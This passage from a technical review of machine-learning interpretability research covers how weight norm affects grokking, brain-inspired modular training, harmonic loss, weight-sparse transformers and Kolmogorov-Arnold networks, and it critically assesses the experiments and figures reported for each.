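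Causation could also run the other way. Lyle and colleagues explain that Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network first finds an efficient general solution, and weight decay can then lower the norm without harming accuracy. On that view, the fall in norm during grokking is partly a result of finding that solution. Only an experiment that sets the norm directly can show whether the norm also affects when grokking happens.

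### Rounding errors and other kinds of model

Prieto and colleagues suggested in 2025 that grokking without regularization can fail because computer arithmetic has limited precision. Networks that choose among several answers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the right answer has a score of 17 and the only other answer has a score of 0. The wrong answer's exponential is then *e*^(−17), or about 0.00000004, times the right answer's. In the usual 32-bit format, adding this ratio to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the right answer is therefore 1, so the loss is zero and the example no longer contributes to learning. According to Ootani, Prieto and colleagues call this failure Softmax Collapse and prevent it with a more stable function.

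Singh and colleagues used that function, StableMax, which converts a score of 17 into 18 instead of about 24 million. The rival in the example therefore keeps a probability of about 5 per cent, and the network still has something to learn. Their networks grokked after about 6,000 iterations, whereas the researchers would have expected it to take on the order of 10,000.

Rounding errors can explain some failures to grok, but not the delays in the MNIST, molecule and teacher–student experiments in *Omnigrok*, which used squared error and so had no softmax to collapse. Weight decay reduces rounding errors by keeping scores small, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this is its main effect. If rounding were the whole problem, StableMax should make weight decay unnecessary. But Singh and colleagues' networks that had no teacher failed to grok without weight decay, even with StableMax, though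 they might have succeeded with more than 15,000 iterations.

Arithmetic precision also affects how much one can learn from a single run. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same random seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. Of these runs, 49 changed from success to failure or the reverse, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. Comparing one run with weight decay to one without it could therefore be misleading.

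Grokking also occurs in models that are not neural networks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* cites studies by Miller and others that found it in linear models, logistic models and Gaussian processes, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to known examples. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* cites Mallinar and colleagues, who found it in a kernel method that learns modular arithmetic without gradient descent. These models have no network weights, so the norm of such weights cannot cause their delay. Weight norm is therefore not a universal explanation for grokking, but it may still matter in networks, since the delay can have different causes in different systems.

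### How the norm sets the clock

The claim about timing has the most support. Liu and colleagues found that the time a transformer took to generalize on addition modulo 113 was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude.

A preprint of March 2026 by Truong, Truong and colleagues, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, develops *Omnigrok*'s formula further. It derives upper and lower bounds on the delay, both proportional to

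ln(‖**W**‖²_memorised / ‖**W**‖²_generalized) / *r*,

where *r* is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. For plain gradient descent *r* is ηγ, and for the AdamW optimizer it is at least that. In 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay (R² of 0.97) and learning rate (0.92). A forecast made at the moment of memorisation was wrong by about 35 per cent on average. The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near a solution, and the researchers acknowledge that their transformer is narrower than this assumption formally requires.

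However, this timing does not reveal the mechanism. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out that linear regression with weight decay also has delays proportional to 1/(ηγ), even though its features never change. Any process that has to wait for weight decay would have a delay that scales similarly.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a preprint of June 2026, goes further by controlling the norm. Truong and colleagues first let small MLPs train freely on addition modulo 59 and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90 per cent. By then it had fallen to about 49 with a weight decay of 3, 55 with 1, and 63 with 0.3. For a given weight decay, it varied by only 1 or 2 per cent when they changed the size of the training set. The norm at which networks generalize is therefore not a true threshold, which should not depend on weight decay, though it resembles one when weight decay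 is fixed.

The researchers then let each network memorise its training data, after which they held its norm at a chosen value. They used 16 random seeds for each setting and varied the learning rate separately. The table gives the median number of steps until the network grokked.

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (15% below the free value) | 1,492 | 587 |
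| 54.6 (the free value) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (15% above) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (30% above) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking does not require reaching any particular one of them. But networks took longer at higher norms. In a finer series of runs, each increase of 10 per cent of the free value roughly doubled the delay, until the delay grew more slowly at the highest norm. At the lower learning rate, networks held at a norm of 71.0 typically needed almost 28,000 steps, so an experiment that stopped at 20,000 could have suggested that a high norm prevents generalization.

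The table also shows that the effective learning rate, meaning the step size relative to the weights, cannot alone explain the delay in these MLPs. One network has a norm of 54.6 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another has a norm of 62.8 and a learning rate of 0.008. The second takes steps about seven times as large relative to its weights, yet it needs about twice as long to generalize. Lyle and colleagues may still be right about their transformers, where changing the learning rate was enough to end the delay.

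When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back and the grokking time stayed within about 15 per cent of normal. Starting with smaller weights also made no lasting difference unless they held the norm down. This suggests that the enlarged initial weights in *Omnigrok* delayed generalization because the norm stayed high for a long time, rather than because it started high.

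The evidence that weight norm affects the time to grok is better for high norms than for low ones. Networks held below the free value grokked sooner, but no sooner than networks that reached similar norms through stronger weight decay, so the speed-up might come from regularization in general. No weight decay the researchers tried produced the slow, high-norm states, so the delay there is easier to attribute to the norm itself. The repeated rescaling had little effect on its own, since networks held at their free value took about as long to grok as undisturbed ones.

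How far this extends depends on the network's design. In a one-layer attention model without layer normalization, the delay grew about twice as steeply with the norm. With layer normalization, no single norm controlled the timing well, because the network rescales its activations regardless of the size of most of its weights. On sparse parity, networks again grokked at a norm that depended on weight decay, but weaker decay alone could produce the high-norm states, so the test could not separate the effect of the norm from that of weight decay. Transformers used for language normally include normalization layers, so their total weight norm is probably a poor guide to when they will generalize.

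## Networks trained to be modular and local

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduce brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises a weight only for its size. In a brain, a long connection uses energy, takes up room and delays the signal. Distance has no effect in an ordinary artificial network, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the output nor the usual penalties. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why brains are so much more modular. Ordinary networks still have some modularity. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had found that trained networks typically divide into clusters more cleanly than untrained ones.

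### The price of a long connection

In the simplest layout, the neurons of each layer sit side by side in a row, and the rows are stacked at a distance *y*. The length *d* of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus *y*. Training minimises

loss = prediction loss + λ (Σ *d*|*w*| + *y* Σ|*b*|),

where the *w* are the weights, the *b* are the constants added at each neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all connections had the same length, this would be the standard L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values. An L1 penalty pulls just as hard on a small weight as on a large one, so it drives useless weights towards zero. With the length term, a connection to a distant neuron must reduce the prediction loss by more in order to survive.

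Suppose a network has to compute *P* = *a* + *c* and *Q* = *b* + *d*. The inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* sit at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, with *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 2.5 in the row above. An L1 penalty can remove the four useless connections, such as the one from *a* to *Q*. The four that remain each have strength 1, but two of them cross, and the horizontal distances of all four add up to 4. Swapping *b* and *c* reduces this total to 2 and separates the network into two parts side by side. The weights add up to 4 in both layouts, so the L1 penalty is the same for each.

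Gradient descent has trouble moving a neuron's function to a better place in the network, because it would have to build a second copy before removing the first, and the loss would be higher while both existed. BIMT therefore pauses about every 200 steps, picks the neurons with the strongest connections in each layer, and swaps each with the neuron in the same layer that shortens the wiring most, provided a swap shortens it at all.

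Liu and colleagues compared the method's ingredients on a network trained to output *x*₁*x*₄ + *x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₄ − *x*₂*x*₃. With L1 alone the network was sparse but tangled, while the full method gave two clear parallel parts and a lower test loss. Networks trained with the length term also withstood the deletion of their smallest weights better than those trained with L1 alone. Adding swaps made little difference to this, so here they improved the layout but not the sparsity.

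### Formulas, addition and digits

One of their formula tests is a harder version of the *P* and *Q* example. The first output is *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and the second is (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³. The trained network split into two parts with no visible connection between them. In another test, three outputs were sums of the same squares, and the network computed each square once and shared it. A third network was trained to compute the distance √[(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²], and a single active neuron in one layer tracked the quantity under the root. These networks built their squares and roots from one fixed nonlinear function, whereas Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn nonlinear functions on their connections.

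| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Training for modularity and locality raised the loss about elevenfold on the distance formula, and the network made a third more mistakes on the digits. The losses stayed small, however, and Liu and colleagues describe the decline in performance as modest or absent.

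The network for modular addition formed a tree with three branches. Two of them arranged the numbers in a circle and the third in a bow tie. Earlier studies needed principal component analysis to find such circles, but here they lined up with individual neurons. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. Each branch probably only narrows down the answer, as each circle does in the pizza algorithm. Liu and colleagues instead compare the branches to voters whose majority corrects errors, but a vote among three should usually still give the right answer after losing one voter.

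For the digits, the researchers placed the network in three dimensions so that the images could stay two-dimensional. BIMT removed the connections to the border pixels, which are always blank, and moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other.

### Recurrent networks that look like brains

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons on a square grid. They trained it on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so a network could usefully reuse groups of neurons. About 100 neurons remained important after training, and the researchers grouped them by how much each neuron's activity varied in each task.

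Neurons in the same group were usually neighbours. To test whether this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the neurons' positions 10,000 times and counted how many neurons had no neighbour from their own group. The BIMT network had far fewer such neurons than its shuffled versions. For a network trained with L1 alone, the count was no different from that of its shuffled versions.

The result for L1 was expected, because L1 ignores position and leaves the neurons in an arbitrary order. A fairer control would rearrange the trained L1 network's neurons to shorten the wiring as much as possible, which would not change what the network computes. If the same clusters then appeared, BIMT would only be making visible the groups that ordinary sparse training also produces. There is some evidence that BIMT does more, since on the grid it reached a given error with fewer active neurons and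 less wiring than L1. But when the researchers arranged the neurons in a line, the two methods performed about equally, both on these tasks and on a harder set of 84.

Achterberg and colleagues studied a similar idea from a neuroscience perspective in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023). The units in their networks have positions in three-dimensional space, and the penalty also depends on how signals travel through the network. These networks also became modular, with similar units close together and a few links that keep the paths between all parts short. They also developed a mixed-selective code, in which a single unit responds to several aspects of a task, so a modular network can still be hard to interpret neuron by neuron.

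Sheeran (2024) found in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* that these constraints lead to a narrow range of structures, which are easy to interpret for someone who knows the constraints. In *Paying the Price for Reach*, networks with 100 or more units responded differently to a stronger wiring penalty than networks with 50 units, although all of them performed their task accurately.

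### When a cluster is a module

A diagram can make a network look more modular than it is. In *Seeing is Believing*, the thickness of each line shows the strength of a weight relative to the strongest one in its layer. The researchers draw every weight and note that the diagrams look sparse only because readers miss very thin lines. A hundred connections at 1 per cent of the maximum strength can together carry as much signal as the strongest one.

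To show that a cluster does one job, a researcher has to remove it and find that the job fails while others continue. Removing a different cluster of the same size should have a different effect. The knock-out test on modular addition shows that each branch is necessary, but all three serve the same task, so the test could not show whether other tasks would survive. The 20 tasks in *Growing Brains* would suit a removal test well, but the paper identifies clusters from activity alone and does not report removing any. A cluster's activity could vary a great deal during a task even if other neurons perform it.

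Nainani (2024) tested BIMT from outside the group, on a small digit classifier, in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He compared it with ordinary training, L1 alone, and L1 with either BIMT's length term or its neuron swaps. He gave each network an image of a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value for an 8, and measured how close the output came to the network's output for the 8. He took the neurons with the largest effect as a candidate circuit for detecting closed loops. He reports that BIMT gave better and sparser circuits in less time. But a neuron that recognises an 8 as a whole would also have a large effect. Nainani also paired 5 with 6, and a neuron that detects loops should matter for both pairs.

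*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) builds mainly on BIMT and extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. It adds methods for extracting the modules and determining what they do, so researchers do not have to rely on a picture of the network.

These results don't show that BIMT works on large models. The original experiments took at most two hours on an ordinary computer processor. Transformers are especially difficult because all their layers share the residual stream, so a swap there has to happen in every layer at once. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalization from their small transformer because it conflicts with sparsity. They leave open whether fine-tuning a large language model with BIMT would work.

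### Classifying by distance

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, try to build in readability by changing only a network's last step. Normally, the network multiplies its final activation **x** by a weight vector **w**ᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Harmonic loss uses the distance between the two vectors instead:

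*d*ᵢ = ‖**w**ᵢ − **x**‖,  *p*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ^(−*n*) / (*d*₁^(−*n*) + *d*₂^(−*n*) + …).

The loss is still the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With *n* = 2 and distances of 1, 2 and 2, the three classes get probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and doubling all the distances does not change these probabilities.

The probability of a class reaches 1 when **x** lies exactly on **w**ᵢ, so training has a definite end point, and **w**ᵢ becomes the centre of its class. With softmax, the probability reaches 1 only if the scores grow without limit, which encourages ever larger weights. Distances tend to be nearly equal in high-dimensional spaces, so *n* has to be larger there. For a version of GPT-2, the researchers used *n* = 28, which makes a class 5 per cent further away than another about a quarter as probable.

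On addition modulo 31, MLPs trained with harmonic loss placed the numbers on a flat circle in almost every run, while standard MLPs often did not. Across five small tasks, models with harmonic loss needed either much less data than standard models or about as much, and they showed less grokking. On MNIST, a one-layer classifier was 92.49 per cent accurate with harmonic loss and 92.50 per cent without. The weights of the harmonic-loss classifier looked like images of the digits and were close to zero at the borders.

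The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The model trained with harmonic loss had a slightly lower validation loss, 3.146 compared with 3.159, but Baek and colleagues also gave it a learning rate ten times as high. Word pairs such as *jump* and *jumped* formed better parallelograms for all 12 relations they tested, but they measured this only in the first two principal components of the word vectors and did not test whether the model uses the parallelograms. The layers between the word vectors and the output, where most of the computation happens, keep their standard design. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) tries other measures of distance and notes that research on the method has been limited in scope.

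### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The most thorough tests of networks trained to be readable come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Unlike BIMT, this method doesn't give neurons positions or connections lengths, so any modularity has to come from sparsity. The removed weights are exactly zero, whereas the faint lines in a BIMT diagram are small, nonzero weights.

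The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening mark and another distinguishes double from single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string. The circuit needs only nine connections, but its four main components have 41 in total, so they may have other functions. Gao and colleagues also warn that fixing the rest of the network at its average values is a fairly lenient test. Their circuits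 did much worse when they substituted other values that occur in normal text.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with the whole network intact. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

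*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers.

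Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model to match the dense model's computations, along with linear maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second edit, to a signal for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

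## Are Kolmogorov-Arnold networks more accurate and easier to read?

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) changes the parts of a network, whereas brain-inspired modular training and weight-sparse transformers keep the usual parts and remove connections. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection has a single weight and each neuron applies a fixed curve. In a KAN, each connection has its own curve, which training adjusts, and the nodes only add up their inputs. In *KAN*, Liu and colleagues claim that this design makes networks more accurate and easier to read than MLPs on small scientific problems.

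### A theorem that seemed useless

The design takes its name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. According to the theorem, one can build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range from continuous functions of one variable and addition:

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,₁(*x*₁) + φ_q,₂(*x*₂) + … + φ_q,ₙ(*x*ₙ)),

where *q* runs from 1 to 2*n* + 1. A function of two variables needs ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. A function of 100 variables needs 20,301 curves in total, which sounds far easier than filling a 100-dimensional space with examples.

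But these curves can be jagged, even fractal, so no network could learn them in practice. For this reason, Girosi and Poggio called Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant in the title of a 1989 paper.

Liu and colleagues reply that the theorem has to cover the worst continuous functions, while physicists mostly care about typical ones, which tend to be smooth and made of simple steps. They also drop the theorem's limit of two layers. For example, the function

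exp(sin(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) + sin(*x*₃² + *x*₄²))

needs only smooth curves if the network has three layers, one each for the squares, the sines and the exponential. With two layers, smooth curves may not be enough. The researchers know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks, so it inspired the design but does not guarantee that a KAN will learn a given function.

### Curves on the connections

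The curve on each connection has two parts:

φ(*x*) = *w*_b · *x*/(1 + e^(−*x*)) + *w*_s · spline(*x*).

The first is a fixed base function that makes training easier, and the second is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. A cubic spline on *G* intervals is a sum of *G* + 3 overlapping bumps, and training adjusts the height of each bump. Changing one bump's height alters the curve only near that bump. The signals can drift outside the range the intervals cover, so training also moves the intervals.

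A researcher can train a KAN on a coarse grid of, say, three intervals, then fit a finer spline to each learned curve and continue training. Enlarging an MLP normally means training a new one from scratch. But a grid can be too fine. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five hidden nodes on 1,000 examples of exp(sin π*x* + *y*²), and its test error was lowest at about 50 intervals. The network has 15 curves, so at about 67 intervals it has as many adjustable numbers as examples. A KAN with a single hidden node, which is all this function needs, reached a lower error.

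Nodes that only add cannot multiply directly, but a KAN can use the identity

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²)/2.

A KAN can multiply *x* and *y* with two hidden nodes. One adds *x* and *y*, and the other receives their squares and adds those. The output is half the square of the first node's value minus half the second's. For 3 and 2, the hidden nodes hold 5 and 13, so the output is (25 − 13)/2 = 6. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five hidden nodes to multiply, pruning left two nodes that worked this way. For positive numbers, a KAN learned to divide with one hidden node, using *x*/*y* = exp(log *x* − log *y*).

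### The first accuracy results

Liu and colleagues prove that if a function has an exact representation with sufficiently smooth curves, cubic splines can approximate it with an error that falls as *G*⁻⁴. The number of parameters grows in proportion to *G*, so the predicted scaling exponent is 4, and doubling the parameters cuts the error to a sixteenth. An older theory predicts an exponent of 4/*d* for cubic pieces and *d* variables, so with 100 variables, doubling the parameters would reduce the error by less than 3 per cent.

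The researchers tested the prediction on five functions they knew had smooth representations, one of them with 100 variables. The KANs improved at close to the predicted rate, while the MLPs improved more slowly and soon levelled off. On one function they examined more closely, the typical error followed the predicted exponent, but a few large errors brought the overall exponent down to about 3. The researchers had also chosen network shapes that suited the functions, which a scientist cannot do when the function behind the data is unknown.

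Liu and colleagues then fitted 15 special functions from mathematics and physics without knowing a suitable representation in advance. KANs again had lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On 27 of the *Feynman Lectures* equations from the AI Feynman tests, KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average. An MLP had the lowest error on nine of them, although the comparison included three kinds of KAN. The researchers suspect that these equations are too smooth to give KANs an advantage.

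KANs had their largest advantage over MLPs in solving a differential equation, the Poisson equation on a square. A KAN with ten hidden nodes had a squared error of about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about a hundred times as many parameters. But the solution was a short formula, sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*²), and Liu and colleagues concede that this may favour KANs. Their KANs took about ten times as long to train as MLPs, partly because computers process a batch of different curves less efficiently than one shared curve.

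The best-known comparison comes from knot theory. The signature of a knot is a whole number that stays the same however one deforms the knot. DeepMind researchers had predicted it from 17 other properties with 78.0 per cent accuracy, using an MLP of about 300,000 parameters. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that a laboratory at Georgia Tech soon found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach 80 per cent. The original MLP was therefore far larger than it needed to be, and its comparison with the KAN is weak evidence about which design needs fewer parameters.

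### From a trained network to a formula

A KAN with dozens of curves is no easier to read than a table of weights, so Liu and colleagues simplify it in several steps. For the example exp(sin π*x* + *y*²), they start with five hidden nodes and train with two penalties. One is an L1 penalty on the average size of each curve's output, similar to the one in brain-inspired modular training but not weighted by distance. The other is an entropy penalty, which favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. Two connections of strength 1 have the same L1 penalty as one of strength 2, but their entropy is ln 2 instead of zero.

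After training, the program removes nodes whose incoming or outgoing signals are weak, which leaves one hidden node and three curves. The user recognises the curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, and replaces each with *cf*(*ax* + *b*) + *d*, where *f* is the recognised function. The program can also suggest functions. Further training adjusts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, giving the formula 1.0e^(1.0*y*² + 1.0 sin(3.14*x*)).

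Unlike AI Feynman's search, which usually either succeeds or fails outright, a KAN gives the user curves to look at even when no simple formula describes them. But the user has to choose the network's starting shape, the strength of the penalties, the list of permitted functions and which terms to discard.

These choices affect the answer. In some models of a crystal, electrons with certain energies spread through the material while others stay trapped, and the boundary between them is called the mobility edge. For one such model, with energy *E* and two settings α and λ, the true edge is

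α*E* + 2λ − 2 = 0.

After Liu and colleagues limited the curves to straight lines and parabolas, the KAN gave

21.06α*E* + 45.13λ − 54.45 + 1.52*E*² + 3.55α² + 0.66*E* + 0.91α = 0,

which classified 99.0 per cent of the cases correctly. They suggest that the user could cross out the small terms and round the rest. If one first divides by 21.06, the main terms become α*E* + 2.14λ − 2.59, which rounds to α*E* + 2λ − 3. If one instead scales the formula so that λ has the coefficient 2, they become 0.93α*E* + 2λ − 2.41, which rounds to the correct formula. A user who did not know the answer would have to test both versions on the data.

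On a harder model, the automatic formula was a complicated combination of sines, arctangents and exponentials with an accuracy of 97.1 per cent. Manual choices led to simpler formulas with accuracies between 95.4 and 97.7 per cent, but none had the form of the true equation. In the knot problem, a KAN produced a formula close to DeepMind's only after the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials. They also used KANs to search for relations among all 18 knot properties without choosing one to predict. The KANs found three relations, all of which mathematicians already knew.

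### KAN 2.0

*KAN 2.0* (2024) adds ways to build scientific knowledge into KANs and to extract it from them. It introduces nodes that multiply, so a network can compute *xy* in one visible step. A compiler turns a known formula into a KAN, which can then train on data to learn corrections. The compiler handled all 120 equations in a Feynman test set. A new score for the importance of a connection also accounts for whether later layers use its signal, because even a strong signal has no effect if they don't.

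Another tool looks for structure in any function, including a trained MLP. For instance, if *f* is a function of *x* plus a function of *y*, then the mixed second derivative ∂²*f*/∂*x*∂*y* is zero everywhere. The tool repeats such tests on ever larger groups of variables and draws a tree of how the variables combine. On two simple formulas it found the correct tree for both a KAN and an MLP, so this sort of readability does not require a KAN.

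The researchers used the method to look for conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. For a mass on a spring with position *x* and momentum *p*, in suitable units, d*x*/d*t* = *p* and d*p*/d*t* = −*x*. The energy *H* = ½(*x*² + *p*²) then changes at the rate *x* · *p* + *p* · (−*x*) = 0. They trained KANs to output quantities whose rate of change is zero for a two-dimensional spring. Training from three random starting points produced three different conserved quantities: the energy in each direction and the angular momentum.

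Other examples showed weaknesses in KANs. In a search for a coordinate change that simplifies the description of a black hole, a KAN got stuck at an error of 10⁻³, while an MLP reached 10⁻⁸. The KAN had joined two valid solutions with opposite signs. After it learned the MLP's smooth solution, finer grids reduced its error to 10⁻¹⁵. Starting from scientific knowledge did not always help. When modeling how an elastic material stretches, a KAN that started from the approximate textbook law ended with an error of 7 × 10⁻³, while one that started from random curves reached 6 × 10⁻⁹ and found the correct formula.

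The step from curves to named functions is also sensitive to noise. For a particle moving near the speed of light, the kinetic energy contains *x*^(−1/2), but *x*^(1/2) fitted the learned curve slightly better. To choose the right exponent, the researchers had to use their knowledge that this energy grows without limit as the particle approaches light speed. The only errors in this example were small ones from training, so noisy laboratory data would make the choice harder. The structure tests are also sensitive to noise because they rely on second derivatives. Adding 0.01 sin(100*x*) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its second derivative by as much as 100.

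### Comparisons at equal size and cost

Each connection in a KAN requires more storage and computation than one in an MLP. With cubic splines on five intervals, a KAN connection has about 11 adjustable numbers and needs about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one number and two operations for an MLP connection. These figures follow from formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), which compared the two designs at equal numbers of parameters and at equal numbers of operations.

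| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 general machine-learning datasets | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP ahead on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP ahead on 1, the other depends on the budget |
| 8 formulas, equal parameters | KAN ahead on 7 |
| 8 formulas, equal operations | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, about equal on 5 |

Yu and colleagues then replaced the MLPs' fixed curves with splines. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. Liu and colleagues had left open whether KANs benefit from learning their curves or from having them on the connections, and this result suggests that the benefit comes from learning them. Splines did little to improve MLPs on images.

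The formula tests may underrate KANs somewhat. Yu and colleagues used at most 20 grid intervals, whereas Liu and colleagues refined some of their grids to 1,000 and used a different optimizer, L-BFGS. However, the ranking stayed largely the same when Yu and colleagues tried L-BFGS on four of the other datasets.

Yu and colleagues also tested an early claim that KANs forget less than MLPs when they learn tasks in sequence. Liu and colleagues had trained networks on five peaks of a curve, one after another. The KAN kept the earlier peaks and the MLP lost them, which would be expected if each new example changes a spline only locally. Yu and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in three stages, first 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. With 400,000 parameters, the KAN recognised 95 per cent of the last group and none of the first two, while the MLP still recognised 74 per cent of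 the first group and 65 per cent of the second. Different digits share many pixel values, so training on a new group probably changes the same parts of the splines that the old groups relied on.

Results on tabular data are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 classification datasets. For predicting airflow, *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found an MLP slightly but consistently more accurate, although the best KAN was much smaller and trained much faster. Because this difference in size made the comparison hard to interpret, the study then tested smaller MLPs.

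Which network does better can also depend on the MLP's settings. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) used networks to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a particle-like twist in a field. The KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than an MLP with default settings did. Against an MLP with a better activation function and learning rate, the difference shrank to less than 10⁻⁴, and the better network depended on whether both got the same number of passes through the data or the same training time. This helps explain why published comparisons disagree. According to the study, KANs are still the safer default for this problem because they succeeded more often with the same number of passes.

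Operation counts can also overstate how much computation KANs need. In a cubic spline with 50 intervals, only 4 of the 53 bumps are nonzero for any given input. The usual formula still counts about 1,563 operations, because graphics processors work fastest when they compute everything in one block. Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that a specialised chip can skip the 49 bumps that are zero, so its computation does not grow with the number of intervals. Each connection still takes more computation than in an MLP, so a KAN has to be smaller to make up for it. Skipping bumps is useful for devices such as optical receivers, which run a trained network many times, but it does not reduce the computation needed for training on ordinary hardware.

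### Rewriting a KAN as an MLP

Any KAN whose curves consist only of splines is equivalent to some MLP. The simplest spline bump is a tent that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and falls back to 0 at *x* = 2. If (*x*)₊ means *x* for positive *x* and zero otherwise, the tent is

(*x*)₊ − 2(*x* − 1)₊ + (*x* − 2)₊.

At *x* = 1.5 this gives 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5, as it should. Each term is a neuron with the standard ReLU activation. Cubic bumps can be built the same way from the cubes of such terms. An MLP can therefore use one group of neurons for each curve and add their outputs, as the KAN does.

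Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, calculate how many parameters an MLP needs to reproduce a KAN. The number can grow roughly as the square of the KAN's if every weight is counted, including the zeros, but counting only nonzero weights can avoid this growth. They built KANs by hand for four of Liu and colleagues' five test functions and converted them into MLPs with the same error. MLPs can therefore represent these functions just as accurately, though with more parameters. The accuracy of the MLPs in the original experiment levelled off because training did not find such solutions.

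Ni and colleagues also dispute the claim that KANs avoid the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of parameters needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They prove that KANs face this growth for some smooth functions. For functions with bounded first and second derivatives, the proven minimum number of parameters grows tenfold with every eight extra inputs if the error must be a tenth of a certain threshold. Liu and colleagues had already accepted that no method can avoid exponential growth for all smooth functions, and their exponent of 4 applies only when a smooth representation exists. Earlier work had shown that MLPs can also avoid exponential growth on functions made of simple parts, if their connections match those parts.

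KANs and MLPs still differ in which functions they learn easily. A single KAN layer can compute *x*₁² + *x*₂² because every nonlinear step depends on one input, but in (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² the inputs interact before the square. Ni and colleagues compared KANs with the best of four types of MLP on many functions of both kinds. KANs had a large advantage on the first kind. On the second kind the advantage shrank sharply, and MLPs often did better when both networks had to be very small. With the largest size limits, KANs were again ahead on sums of squares with 16 inputs.

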